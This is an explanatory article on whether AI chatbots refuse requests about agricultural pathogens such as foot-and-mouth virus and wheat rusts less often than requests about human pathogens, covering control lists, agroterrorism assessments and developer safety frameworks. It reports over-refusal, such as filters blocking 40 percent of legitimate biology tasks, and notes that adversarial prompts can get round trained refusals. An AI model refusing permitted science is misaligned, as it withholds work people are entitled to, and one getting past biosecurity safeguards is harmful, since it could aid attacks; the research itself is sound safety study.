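# Do AI models refuse less when asked about livestock and crop pathogens than about human ones?

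## Agricultural pathogens, official hazard lists and how refusals work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can explain a great deal of biology. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work, such as vaccine development, and deliberate harm. Developers therefore train their models to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and many also run separate filters that block such requests. Their public concern has focused mainly on diseases that kill many people. An agricultural pathogen is an organism or virus that causes disease in livestock or crops, whether or not it can infect people. Agroterrorism is the deliberate introduction of an animal or plant disease to cause economic loss, fear or instability. The question is whether AI models refuse dangerous requests about agricultural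 pathogens less often than equally dangerous requests about human pathogens.

A model that learned to refuse from examples about smallpox and anthrax may answer questions about a cattle virus as ordinary veterinary science. Farmers, vets and plant breeders also ask about livestock and crop diseases every day, which gives developers a motive to keep refusals few. But dangerous biology has much the same vocabulary whatever the host, so a safeguard that reacts to words such as "pathogen" might stop a question about wheat as readily as one about people. Governments also include some livestock and crop diseases with human ones on control lists, and a developer who built safeguards from those lists would cover both.

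### Pathogens of people, animals and plants

Some pathogens, such as the smallpox virus, infect only people. Others, called zoonotic pathogens, pass between animals and people. The anthrax bacterium, for example, infects grazing animals and can kill people who come into contact with it. Many others harm only animals or plants. These include the fungi that cause wheat rust and, for practical purposes, foot-and-mouth disease virus, which very rarely infects people and causes only mild illness when it does.

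Anthrax kills cattle, so it counts as an agricultural pathogen, but it makes a poor test case because it also endangers people. That danger is enough to explain a model's refusal, so the refusal doesn't show how the model would respond to a threat to cattle alone. Diseases that people rarely catch give clearer evidence.

Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. It causes fever and painful blisters. Most adult animals survive, but they lose weight and give less milk. The virus spreads so easily that authorities often slaughter infected herds and stop livestock from being moved. Importing countries also ban meat and live animals from the affected area.

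Stem rust, leaf rust and stripe rust are fungal diseases of wheat that Park (2015) tracks across Australia in *Long Term Surveys of Pathogen Populations Underpin Sustained Control*. They weaken the plant and shrivel the grain, so they damage the harvest first, and the smaller crop then affects trade. Stem rust and leaf rust have been in Australia at least since European colonisation, while stripe rust first appeared there in 1979. Breeders protect wheat with resistance genes, but new strains of rust can overcome them. Ug99, a type of stem rust that scientists identified in Uganda in 1999, has already overcome several of these genes, and Farm Biosecurity, an Australian advice service for farmers, expects many Australian wheat varieties to be susceptible. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Identify priority plant pests and diseases* includes Ug99 among the pests that pose the greatest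 risk to the country's industries and environment.

### The US Select Agent list

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin whose possession and transfer the United States regulates because it threatens people, animals or plants. In 1996 Congress, worried about how easily people could legally obtain dangerous organisms, ordered the health department to list agents that threaten public health. A 2002 law, passed after the previous year's anthrax attacks killed five people, extended the scheme to agents that threaten agriculture. The health department, through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the agriculture department, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), now run the programme together. According to a fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), laboratories that hold a listed agent must register, accept inspections and report any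 theft, loss or release, and their staff must pass an FBI security assessment.

The December 2025 fact sheet gives a total of 63 agents and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* divides them by the department in charge: 36 are under the health department, 13 are under the agriculture department's veterinary service, 6 are under its plant service, and the two departments share the remaining 8. These sections only loosely match the hosts that the agents infect. For example, the plague bacterium, which rodents carry, is in the health section, and avian influenza virus, which can infect people, is in the veterinary section.

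Foot-and-mouth disease virus, in the veterinary section, has the list's highest grade, Tier 1. Regulators created that grade in 2012 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Smallpox virus, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium are also Tier 1. Foot-and-mouth disease virus hardly ever infects people, so it must have qualified because of the harms other than mass casualties. The only other Tier 1 agent in the veterinary section is rinderpest (cattle plague) virus. None of the six plant agents on the list is Tier 1, and none is a wheat rust.

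A disease can be serious and still be absent from the list. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) sets out what the law tells the agriculture department to consider:

- how much the agent harms animals or plants, and how far it cuts the output and sales of the goods that come from them;
- how severe a disease it causes and how it reaches its hosts;
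- whether effective treatments and preventive measures exist;
- whether listing would hold back research on the disease by more than the risk justifies;
- anything else that the department considers appropriate for protecting animals, plants and their products.

The same rule removed five agents in January 2025, including African horse sickness virus. APHIS agreed with an objector that the disease can kill horses, but replied that the law concerns an agent's likely use in bioterrorism and the probable effects, which can't be judged from deadliness alone. The virus depends on insects to spread, and vaccines exist abroad. APHIS also removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, partly because the regulations had held up vaccine research.

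Similar reasoning may explain why the rusts are missing, though this is conjecture. Breeders need living rust to test which wheat varieties resist it, and strict registration would slow them down. The agriculture department also has other ways to mark a disease as serious. APHIS's separate inventory, *Animal and Plant Diseases and Pests of Concern*, is instead based on whether a disease or pest is likely to put the country's food and agriculture infrastructure at significant risk.

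### The Australia Group lists

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls to keep materials and equipment out of chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its lists have no legal force until members write them into national law. The US Commerce Department did this for changes to both pathogen lists in the Federal Register (2023). The Select Agent list governs who may hold a pathogen inside the United States, while the Australia Group's lists cover what exporters need a licence to ship out of a member country.

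Foot-and-mouth disease virus is item 14 in the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), whose current edition is dated 27 March 2026. The list also includes the smallpox virus and the anthrax bacterium, and it does not rank its entries. The Australia Group's separate *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) includes the fungi that cause stem rust and stripe rust but not the fungus that causes leaf rust. Both lists also cover certain genetic material from the listed organisms, as well as modified organisms that contain it.

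| Pathogen | Hosts | US Select Agent list | Australia Group lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | People | Yes, Tier 1 | Yes |
| Anthrax bacterium | Animals and people | Yes, Tier 1 | Yes |
| Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Cloven-hoofed animals | Yes, Tier 1 | Yes |
| Wheat stem rust | Wheat and some other cereals and grasses | No | Yes |
| Wheat stripe rust | Wheat and some other cereals and grasses | No | Yes |
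| Wheat leaf rust | Mainly wheat | No | No |

All five agents that APHIS dropped in 2025 are still on the Australia Group's lists. A developer who used the Select Agent list to define dangerous biology would therefore leave out stem rust, which the Australia Group's lists include. The choice of list also affects how researchers test models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures which biology requests models refuse, labels the prompts that involve select agents. Every prompt in its medium-impact agricultural category has the label, and none in the high-impact category does.

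### Model refusals and provider filters

A chatbot's refusal can come from the model itself or from the system around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes between these two kinds of safeguards.

A model refusal is one that the model itself writes as a result of its training. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. They also have people compare alternative answers, then train the model further by rewarding it for the kind people prefer. The Forum warns that this training changes surface behaviour without removing the underlying capability, that later retraining can undo it, and that adversarial prompts can get round it.

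A provider filter is a separate system that the company offering the model runs to block requests or answers. Simple filters look for keywords. More elaborate ones use a second language model as a classifier to estimate how likely a text is to contain harmful material. Filters also make mistakes, and the Forum notes that they may block a good deal of legitimate science.

A filter that blocks a request before an AI model has written anything hides whether the model itself would have refused. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which tested AI agents (models that can use software tools and work through several steps) on biology tasks. On legitimate tasks adapted from published research, a filter blocked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 40 percent of attempts, and the model itself declined in 4 percent. The filter therefore accounts for most of the combined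 44 percent refusal rate.

Users often cannot tell which layer stopped them, because both produce a short message declining to help. Wintermute and colleagues told the two apart by searching the raw record of each run. Filter blocks on Anthropic's models left a status code in the returned data, and blocks by OpenAI and xAI contained fixed phrases. Chat users would not normally see the status code and have no particular reason to know that these phrases come from a filter.

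Some benchmarks, including BioTIER, count filter blocks and model refusals together. This is sensible for measuring whether a user can get the information, but the total doesn't show whether the filter or the model handles crop pathogens differently from human ones. The distinction also matters for fixing the problem, because a provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without a provider's filter, so only the model's training can make it refuse.

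### What counts as a refusal gap

A refusal gap is a lower refusal rate for one group of requests than for another group that is equally dangerous. To measure one, a researcher writes pairs of requests, one about a human pathogen and one about an agricultural pathogen, and puts each to the model several times, because models do not always respond to the same text in the same way. If *h* is the share of attempts in which the model refuses the human version of a pair and *a* is the share for the agricultural version, then over *n* pairs:

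refusal gap = [(*h*₁ − *a*₁) + (*h*₂ − *a*₂) + … + (*h*ₙ − *a*ₙ)] / *n*

Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of requests about human pathogens and 50 percent of the paired requests about agricultural ones. This 30-percentage-point difference is a refusal gap only if the two requests in each pair match in danger, detail and wording.

Detail is the easiest of these to get right. A general question about how a disease spreads and a request for a working procedure call for different responses even when they concern the same organism, so a test that asks general questions about cattle diseases and technical ones about human diseases would find a difference caused by the level of detail rather than the species. A model should also answer harmless requests, such as a farmer's questions about symptoms. Refusing a legitimate, harmless request is called over-refusal.

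Paired prompts need matched wording because a safeguard may respond more to a request's wording than to its content. Wintermute and colleagues compared 16 combinations of model and agent software, and those that refused more of the legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more of the tasks with a concealed hazard. The correlation was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers took this as a sign that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone does not prove this, since a provider that is strict about everything would produce the same pattern, but it is reason enough to include an alarming word in both prompts of a pair or in neither.

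Danger is the hardest to match. The danger relevant to a refusal is the harm the answer would add, which can be written as (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*, where *L* is the loss if an attack succeeds, *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model's help and *p*₀ is the chance with other sources alone. The difference between the two chances is a simple measure of uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Nobody knows these numbers well, and *L* is measured in deaths for human pathogens but in lost herds, harvests and exports for agricultural ones. Smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease are both in Tier 1, but an agent can enter that class through any one of several harms, so two Tier 1 agents are not necessarily equally dangerous. Anyone who claims to have found a refusal gap has to explain how they weighed farm losses against lives.

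Pairing the best-known human disease with the best-known animal disease would avoid that judgement, but the two could still differ in danger. Smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease are both household names, yet a smallpox attack could kill a great many people, so a model that refused more often on smallpox might simply be responding in proportion to the danger. Pathogens paired by danger may instead differ in fame. An obscure crop fungus may deserve the same caution as a famous human pathogen and still draw fewer refusals, because texts about weapons seldom mention it and neither the model nor the filter has learned to associate its name with harm. The lower rate would be a refusal gap by definition, but its cause would be obscurity, and an equally obscure human pathogen might draw just as few refusals. To separate these explanations, a test must include little-known human pathogens and well-known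 agricultural ones, and compare them at similar levels of danger.

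## What threat assessments say about attacks on livestock and crops

The danger of a request about a farm disease depends partly on how much damage an outbreak would do and how likely anyone is to start one deliberately. Natural outbreaks are common enough that auditors and economists have measured their damage in some detail, but deliberate ones are so rare that estimates of their likelihood rest mainly on judgement. Official warnings about agroterrorism draw on both the measurements and the judgements, often without separating them.

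### State programmes and known attacks

At least nine countries had documented programmes for biological weapons against agriculture in the 20th century. The Congressional Research Service's *Agroterrorism*, a 2007 briefing for the US Congress, lists Canada, France, Germany, Iraq, Japan, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. It also lists Egypt, North Korea, Rhodesia and Syria as suspected cases. Iraq's programme included a fungal disease of wheat that it meant to use against Iranian crops in the 1980s, according to *America's Farms Are a Front in the New Cold War*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

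States have seldom used biological weapons against livestock or crops. Germany infected Allied horses and mules with glanders, a bacterial disease, in the First World War. The other examples in the congressional briefing are allegations that Japan used anthrax and rinderpest in the Second World War and that Soviet forces used glanders in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Many governments gave up their programmes around the time of the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. More than 180 countries have now signed it.

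Allegations of deliberate attacks on crops and livestock are hard to settle because a deliberate outbreak can look just like a natural one. The United States and Cuba disputed for years whether one had introduced plant disease into the other's fields. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a research centre at the US military academy, investigators could not attribute any of these outbreaks with much certainty. The historical record may therefore omit real attacks that were mistaken for natural outbreaks and include some false accusations.

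Insurgents, cults and other groups outside government have also attacked farming and food, though the Congressional Research Service counted only a few of the biological cases as terrorism. The table lists the Service's main examples and a 1989 case from a 2026 commentary by a researcher at RAND, a US policy research institute.

| Year | Attackers | Target | Weapon | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
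| 1952 | Mau Mau insurgents, Kenya | Cattle at a mission station | Plant poison | 33 cattle died |
| 1978 | Arab Revolutionary Council | Israeli oranges | Chemical poison | At least 12 people injured; orange exports fell by 40 percent |
| 1984 | Rajneeshee cult, Oregon | Restaurant food | Bacterium that makes people ill | Diners fell ill; the cult hoped to sway a local election |
| 1989 | Unidentified | Chilean grapes sold to the United States | Chemical poison | An import suspension cost Chilean farming $330 million |
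| 1997 | Israeli settlers | Grapevines in two Palestinian villages | Pesticide | Up to 17,000 tonnes of grapes destroyed |

Most assessments of agroterrorism are about spreading disease through herds or fields, which none of these attackers did. The Oregon cult used a living organism, but its victims were people eating in restaurants. The orange and grape cases are still informative about motive, because a small amount of contaminated fruit harmed trade far more than anyone's health.

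Later writers describe much the same record. Segarra (2002) told Congress in *Agroterrorism* that US intelligence agencies had identified no terrorist attack on the country's farm production by July 2002. In *From Fiction to Reality*, an article for the World Organisation for Animal Health, Donachie (2025) still called documented cases rare. Donachie, a vet who manages the organisation's work on biological threats, nevertheless considers agroterrorism a serious and neglected danger.

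### The 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain

The best-measured example of what an animal disease can do to a rich country is Britain's accidental outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Officials suspected the disease at an abattoir in Essex on 19 February and confirmed it the next day, when at least 57 farms already had the virus. According to Donachie, the outbreak began with a pig farmer who had broken the rules on animal feed and failed to report that his pigs were sick. He had committed a crime but did not intend to cause an epidemic.

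The government's contingency plans assumed that no more than ten premises would be infected at any one time. The virus reached more than 2,000 over the next 32 weeks. At the height of the outbreak, more than 10,000 vets, soldiers and other staff were working on it, and they slaughtered and disposed of up to 100,000 animals a day. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) puts the total slaughtered at more than six million. Over four million were killed to control the disease and two million or more for welfare reasons, many because movement bans had left them without enough feed or space.

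The auditors estimated the direct cost to the public sector at over £3 billion. This included nearly £1.4 billion in payments to farmers, nearly £1.3 billion for eradication and £0.3 billion in other public costs. The private sector lost more than £5 billion, but only £0.6 billion of that was in farming, food and their supporting services. Tourism and related businesses lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion, because local authorities closed footpaths and television showed burning carcasses. The whole outbreak cost about £13.8 billion in 2023–24 prices, according to the National Audit Office's *The government is not sufficiently prepared for the increasing risk*.

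The effect on the national economy was much smaller. The Treasury put it at less than 0.2 percent of gross domestic product, or under £2 billion, since people who cancelled a trip to the countryside generally spent the money on something else. Both figures are sound, but the £8 billion counts losses to particular farmers, hoteliers and taxpayers without subtracting what others in the country gained. Which figure a writer quotes often depends on how damaging they want agroterrorism to look.

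Trade restrictions outlasted the disease. Britain's last case of foot-and-mouth came on 30 September 2001, but the country did not regain its international disease-free status until 22 January 2002. The European Commission lifted its remaining restrictions on British meat and animal exports two weeks later, almost a year after the first case.

Trade bans also spread the damage from the bird flu outbreak that wild birds brought to the United States in 2014. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Defense of Animal Agriculture* (2017), authorities killed more than 50 million birds on 232 farms, while trade bans affected 233,770 farms. The report puts the cost of the government's response at $879 million and the total cost to the economy at $3.3 billion.

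The expected yearly loss from deliberate attacks is *r* × *p* × *L*, where *r* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L*, as before, is the loss. The British and American outbreak costs are good evidence about *L* but provide no evidence about *r*, because neither outbreak was a deliberate attack.

### Official assessments in the United States

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began to treat farms as a possible target. The National Research Council's *Countering Agricultural Bioterrorism* (2002) was the first large scientific review of the country's defences in that period. Its panel found that the United States could not rapidly detect and identify many pests and pathogens or respond quickly to a large attack (National Academies, *Better Plan Needed to Protect U.S. Agriculture From Bioterror Attack*, 2002). The panel also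 said that a large attack would probably not cause famine or malnutrition, but could damage the economy, public health and public confidence in food (CIDRAP News, *Experts call for national plan to cope with agricultural bioterrorism*, 2002).

The Congressional Research Service attributed agriculture's vulnerability to the way modern farming works. Farms are spread over open country that is hard to guard, and livestock live close together and travel long distances. Importing countries may also stop buying a product as soon as they hear of certain diseases. Mackelprang and Friedman (2022), in *Agricultural Crop Security*, add that an attack on crops would pose little danger to the attacker's own health. These points suggest that an attack could do harm, but they are not evidence that anyone intends one.

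Cost forecasts vary widely. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers based one on the British outbreak, which it estimated had cost between $1,389 and $4,477 for each animal on which the government paid compensation. It then supposed that an outbreak of similar scale in the larger American herd would lead to the loss of 7.5 million animals:

7.5 million × $1,389 ≈ $10.4 billion

7.5 million × $4,477 ≈ $33.6 billion

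The calculation depends on the assumption that losses rise in proportion to the number of animals. More than half of the British loss was in tourism, in a small country where holidaymakers walk across farmland, so there is little reason to expect the same loss per cow in Kansas. Other estimates in the congressional briefing are lower. A National Defense University study put the cost of an outbreak on ten farms at $2 billion, and the agriculture department estimated in 1994 that African swine fever would cost at least $5.4 billion over ten years if it became established.

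The Congressional Budget Office, which does economic analysis for Congress, wrote in 2004 that the national loss from an attack "would probably be small", because the food industry already copes with bad weather, pests and contaminated batches, and because federal programmes support farm incomes. The Congressional Research Service disagreed because those programmes cover about a third of farm sales, chiefly grains, oilseeds and cotton, and usually exclude meat, poultry, fruit and vegetables. That is a fair objection to the point about farm incomes, but the Treasury's figure for Britain suggests that the budget office was right about the economy as a whole.

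The opening statement at a U.S. House subcommittee hearing in September 2025 described agriculture as a tempting target. Asha George, a former intelligence officer, testified that Russia, North Korea, Iran and China have active offensive biological programmes and that terrorist groups have shown interest in agriculture. She also warned that the United States would be at risk of attack if funding for its defences disappeared, as HSToday's *U.S. Agricultural Defenses Fall Short Against Rising Agroterrorism Threats, Expert Warns Congress* reported.

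At a second hearing in February 2026, a Department of Homeland Security official testified that advances in biotechnology and AI have made it easier for states and others to develop and use biological agents against crops and livestock (Grant 2026, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*). She gave no case or measurement to support this in her written testimony. At the same hearing Jeff Cooper, who manages the department's research on such risks, acknowledged that the essential data for many agricultural agents are limited or incomplete. His programme ranks the risks using computer models that combine information on threats, hazards and consequences, so gaps in the data make the rankings less reliable.

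Matt Allen, who directs the agriculture department's homeland security office, asked the subcommittee not to focus too heavily on disease and to treat threats to seed supplies, satellite navigation, farm labour, cold storage and ports as agroterrorism too. A model developer can learn very little about pathogens from a warning that uses "agroterrorism" this broadly.

### RAND's research on American crops

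Most of the cost forecasts concern livestock. *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026) covers crops in the part of the Midwest that supplies much of the country's food, animal feed and biofuel. It reviews threats by category, from pests and pathogens to drought, supply chains and government policy, and discusses how to prevent, detect and recover from each. The review treats natural, accidental and deliberate harm together.

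Summarizing the findings in the RAND commentary, one of the researchers wrote that natural diseases still absent from American fields could cost the country billions of dollars if they reached its crops, and that engineered pathogens could be far worse. Natural disease has caused large losses before. In the 1970s, when a single genetic strain dominated commercial maize, an outbreak of Southern corn leaf blight destroyed 15 percent of the North American crop. Farmers still plant tens of millions of acres with a small number of high-yield varieties, and by some measures the crop is more uniform now than it was then. The claim about engineered pathogens is a judgement about something that has not happened. Both claims are about losses if a disease gets in, so neither is an estimate of the risk in any given year.

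Hoard and colleagues criticised surveillance more than any other part of the system. Public health agencies test wastewater for the virus that causes COVID-19 and for some other human pathogens, but screening for new crop diseases is minimal. Farm advisers and plant inspectors usually have to wait for a laboratory to identify a disease, which gives it time to spread. The researchers therefore recommend extending human disease surveillance to agricultural pathogens and paying for sensors that work in the field. They also want better ways to tell whether an outbreak was deliberate.

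Weak surveillance makes an outbreak worse whatever its cause, so these proposals don't depend on a high estimate of the terrorist threat. The case for border inspections doesn't either. Inspectors intercepted about 1.7 million prohibited plant and animal products and more than 100,000 pests in the 2025 financial year, according to the customs agency's testimony at the February 2026 hearing. Most travellers who carry prohibited products intend no harm, so these totals are weak evidence of how many people are planning an attack.

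### The return of New World screwworm

American preparations for livestock pests are more advanced, as events in 2026 showed. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae feed on the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. It threatens cattle much as an infectious disease does, and governments respond with many of the same tools. The United States largely eradicated it about 60 years ago. On 3 June 2026 the agriculture department confirmed that it was back, and within three weeks vets had found 15 cases in livestock and pets across Texas and south-eastern New Mexico.

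The fly had been moving north through Mexico, and the department's own model had predicted its return. On 14 January the Department of Homeland Security held an exercise in El Paso, where more than 250 people from federal, state, local and tribal bodies worked through three ways the fly might arrive. Grant reported that the exercise had exposed bottlenecks in laboratories and a need to reach more people outside government. The customs agency had also trained more than 23,000 frontline staff to watch for the fly.

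When the fly appeared, officials could therefore set up quarantine zones and traps, approve drugs under emergency rules and release sterile flies. Releasing sterile flies is the established way to eradicate screwworm, because wild females that mate with sterile males produce no young and the population shrinks. The RAND commentary credits the department with this response and with border measures that delayed the fly's arrival, but notes that none of it kept the fly out. The first three weeks are also too short a period to show whether the response would eradicate it.

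Screwworm is a favourable case for the defenders, who had years of warning and a method that had worked before. A new crop disease might arrive without either, and the commentary reports finding no comparable plan for one. The screwworm outbreak was also not an attack. Allen told the February hearing that his department had seen no sign of deliberate spread in Mexico, although criminal gangs that smuggle cattle across borders were probably helping the fly spread.

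### The Michigan *Fusarium* case

In 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over samples of *Fusarium graminearum* bound for the University of Michigan. The fungus causes head blight, a disease of wheat, barley and other cereals that shrivels the grain and contaminates it with toxins. The announcement of the charges called the fungus a "potential agroterrorism weapon", and policy papers soon repeated the phrase, including one from the Pacific Research Institute (2025), a free-market think tank. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, called the case part of a "persistent and enduring threat".

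One defendant was removed from the country, and the other pleaded guilty to smuggling and was sentenced to time served. At the September 2025 U.S. House hearing, the opening statement cited this and a related prosecution as evidence of the threat to farming, but also said that the accused had intended to do further research on the material in a university laboratory.

Plant pathologists have known of *Fusarium graminearum* in American fields for more than a century, and it remains one of the most common causes of disease in the country's wheat and barley. An attacker would gain much less from releasing a fungus that farmers already fight every year than from releasing one new to the country. Import permits are still justified, because a foreign strain might produce different toxins or resist the fungicides in local use. But the fungus is on neither the Select Agent list nor the Australia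 Group's list of plant pathogens, so regulators have not singled it out for special controls.

A more ordinary explanation for such smuggling is that legitimate researchers evade the rules on transporting samples because the official route is slow. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* lists this among its three main concerns, and also warns that border agents lack standard procedures for identifying the biological material they seize. A smuggled sample can escape containment whatever its owner intended, but it is weak evidence of terrorism. A developer who accepted the "agroterrorism weapon" label would treat questions about a routine wheat disease as questions about a weapon.

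### An attractive target with few attacks

Some evidence supports the view that farming is an easy target. Donachie found that 32 diseases appear on both the World Organisation for Animal Health's list and the Australia Group's list of animal pathogens. He also cites the organisation's finding that only 40 percent of its member countries have the minimum capacity to handle an animal health emergency. He expects an attack to happen eventually. Some groups have at least considered one. Searches of terrorist hideouts in Afghanistan in 2002 found agricultural documents and manuals on poisons for animals and plants.

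But if farming has long been such an easy and attractive target, there should have been more attacks. Tommy Thompson, then the US health secretary, said in 2004 that he could not understand why terrorists had not attacked the food supply when it was so easy to do. RAND's *Hitting America's Soft Underbelly* took up the same question that year. One possible explanation is that sick cattle lack the shock value terrorists want, which the Congressional Research Service thought might make agriculture a second choice. Attacks may also be harder than officials suppose, though not necessarily because attackers lack knowledge. Or a few attacks may have gone unrecognised. Either of the first two explanations would make the threat smaller, while the third would make it larger.

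The absence of past attacks is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in *n* years, and its yearly probability has stayed constant, the highest probability consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/*n*. Fifty years without an attack would be compatible with a chance of up to 6 percent a year. At that probability, the lower PricewaterhouseCoopers figure of $10.4 billion implies an expected loss of about $600 million a year. The true probability could also be close to zero, and the record of past attacks cannot distinguish between the two. Intentions can change as well, which is why the Heritage Foundation puts more weight on rivalry with China than on the history of terrorism.

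The same uncertainty applies to human pathogens, which terrorists have also rarely used. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason for a model to treat a cattle virus more leniently than a human virus, and the difference in severity is a better reason.

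## Which biological harms developers and laws set out to prevent

An epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease can cost billions without killing anyone, so a safety rule that counted only human deaths would not cover it. Several developers and legislatures also count economic damage, but their thresholds range from $1 billion to hundreds of billions, so a livestock epidemic can easily meet some of them and not others.

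AI developers address biological harms in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what protections it adds once a model has them. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product. Frameworks deal with the worst outcomes, while usage policies also cover less serious crimes, so a company can leave a cattle disease out of its framework but cover it in its usage policy.

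### Anthropic

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

The independent notes *CB Threat Models* explain that CB-1 is the threshold for known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss, and it does not mention animals or plants.

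The word "damages" could include economic loss, but Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If "catastrophic" means the same in the threshold, an epidemic that ruined one country's cattle farmers would not meet it. A crop disease that destroyed a staple food across several continents might, even if it infected no people.

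CB-2 concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and use a novel weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and estimates that perhaps hundreds of the scarce experts exist worldwide. It revised this threshold on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording was about help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and that Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

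A second footnote limits CB-2 to events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Natural foot-and-mouth disease virus is not novel, so it falls outside CB-2 however costly an outbreak is. An engineered strain might count as novel, but it would still have to do far more damage than the British outbreak of 2001, which cost less than 0.2 percent of national output. The British economy shrank by about 10 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

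Anthropic's usage policy has explicitly banned using Claude to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons since August 2025, according to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025). The summary mentions no minimum amount of damage, so the ban would cover a livestock virus if someone meant to use it as a weapon.

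### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. An attack that killed nobody could therefore qualify on economic damage alone. The first version, from 2023, already included the economic figure, alongside severe harm to or the death of "many individuals".

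OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the danger meets five criteria:

- someone can identify a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm could reach the severe-harm figures;
- nobody could have achieved the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021;
- people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

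OpenAI's three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Agricultural disease on its own would probably meet the last of the five criteria for tracking, since an epidemic hurts farmers within days. It would be less likely to meet the criterion for the size of the harm. OpenAI also has a list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons but not agricultural disease.

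A model reaches the High threshold in OpenAI's biological category if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create "known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI doesn't specify whether the threat must infect people, animals or plants. On its own, the phrase would include foot-and-mouth disease virus, though the framework's general aim of preventing severe harm suggests that OpenAI means deadlier agents.

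A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. The CDC reserves its top category for agents such as smallpox virus that spread easily or kill many people, and OpenAI associates this threshold with millions of deaths. The second is that the model, when connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out all the engineering or synthesis of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human help. Foot-and-mouth disease virus is regulated as a select agent. Wheat stem rust is not a select agent but is subject to export controls, and the threshold does not specify which regulations count.

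These definitions may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to the cyber abilities of a new model, Astra, so there is no particular reason to expect new wording on biology. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

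OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). OpenAI lists this ban under the heading "Protect people", but neither the ban nor the heading sets a minimum number of victims. The next item forbids "illicit activities, goods, or services", so asking for help smuggling infected animals past a quarantine would break that rule even if no weapon were involved.

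### Google DeepMind and the wider industry

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its thresholds, called critical capability levels, as levels at which a model without extra protection may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition gives no figure for deaths or financial losses. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework tied its CBRN level to help with a mass casualty event, which would have excluded a cattle disease. The September 2025 version refers instead to harm on a severe scale and does not specify whether economic harm can be severe enough.

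The leading developers set the same high bar in their joint work. The Frontier Model Forum restricted its 2025 brief on biological misuse to "severe and large-scale catastrophic scenarios", because its members' own frameworks concentrate on the most severe risks. It gives the example of someone creating and using a bioweapon. The Forum doesn't exclude animal or plant disease, but readers have to judge whether a wheat epidemic would count as catastrophic.

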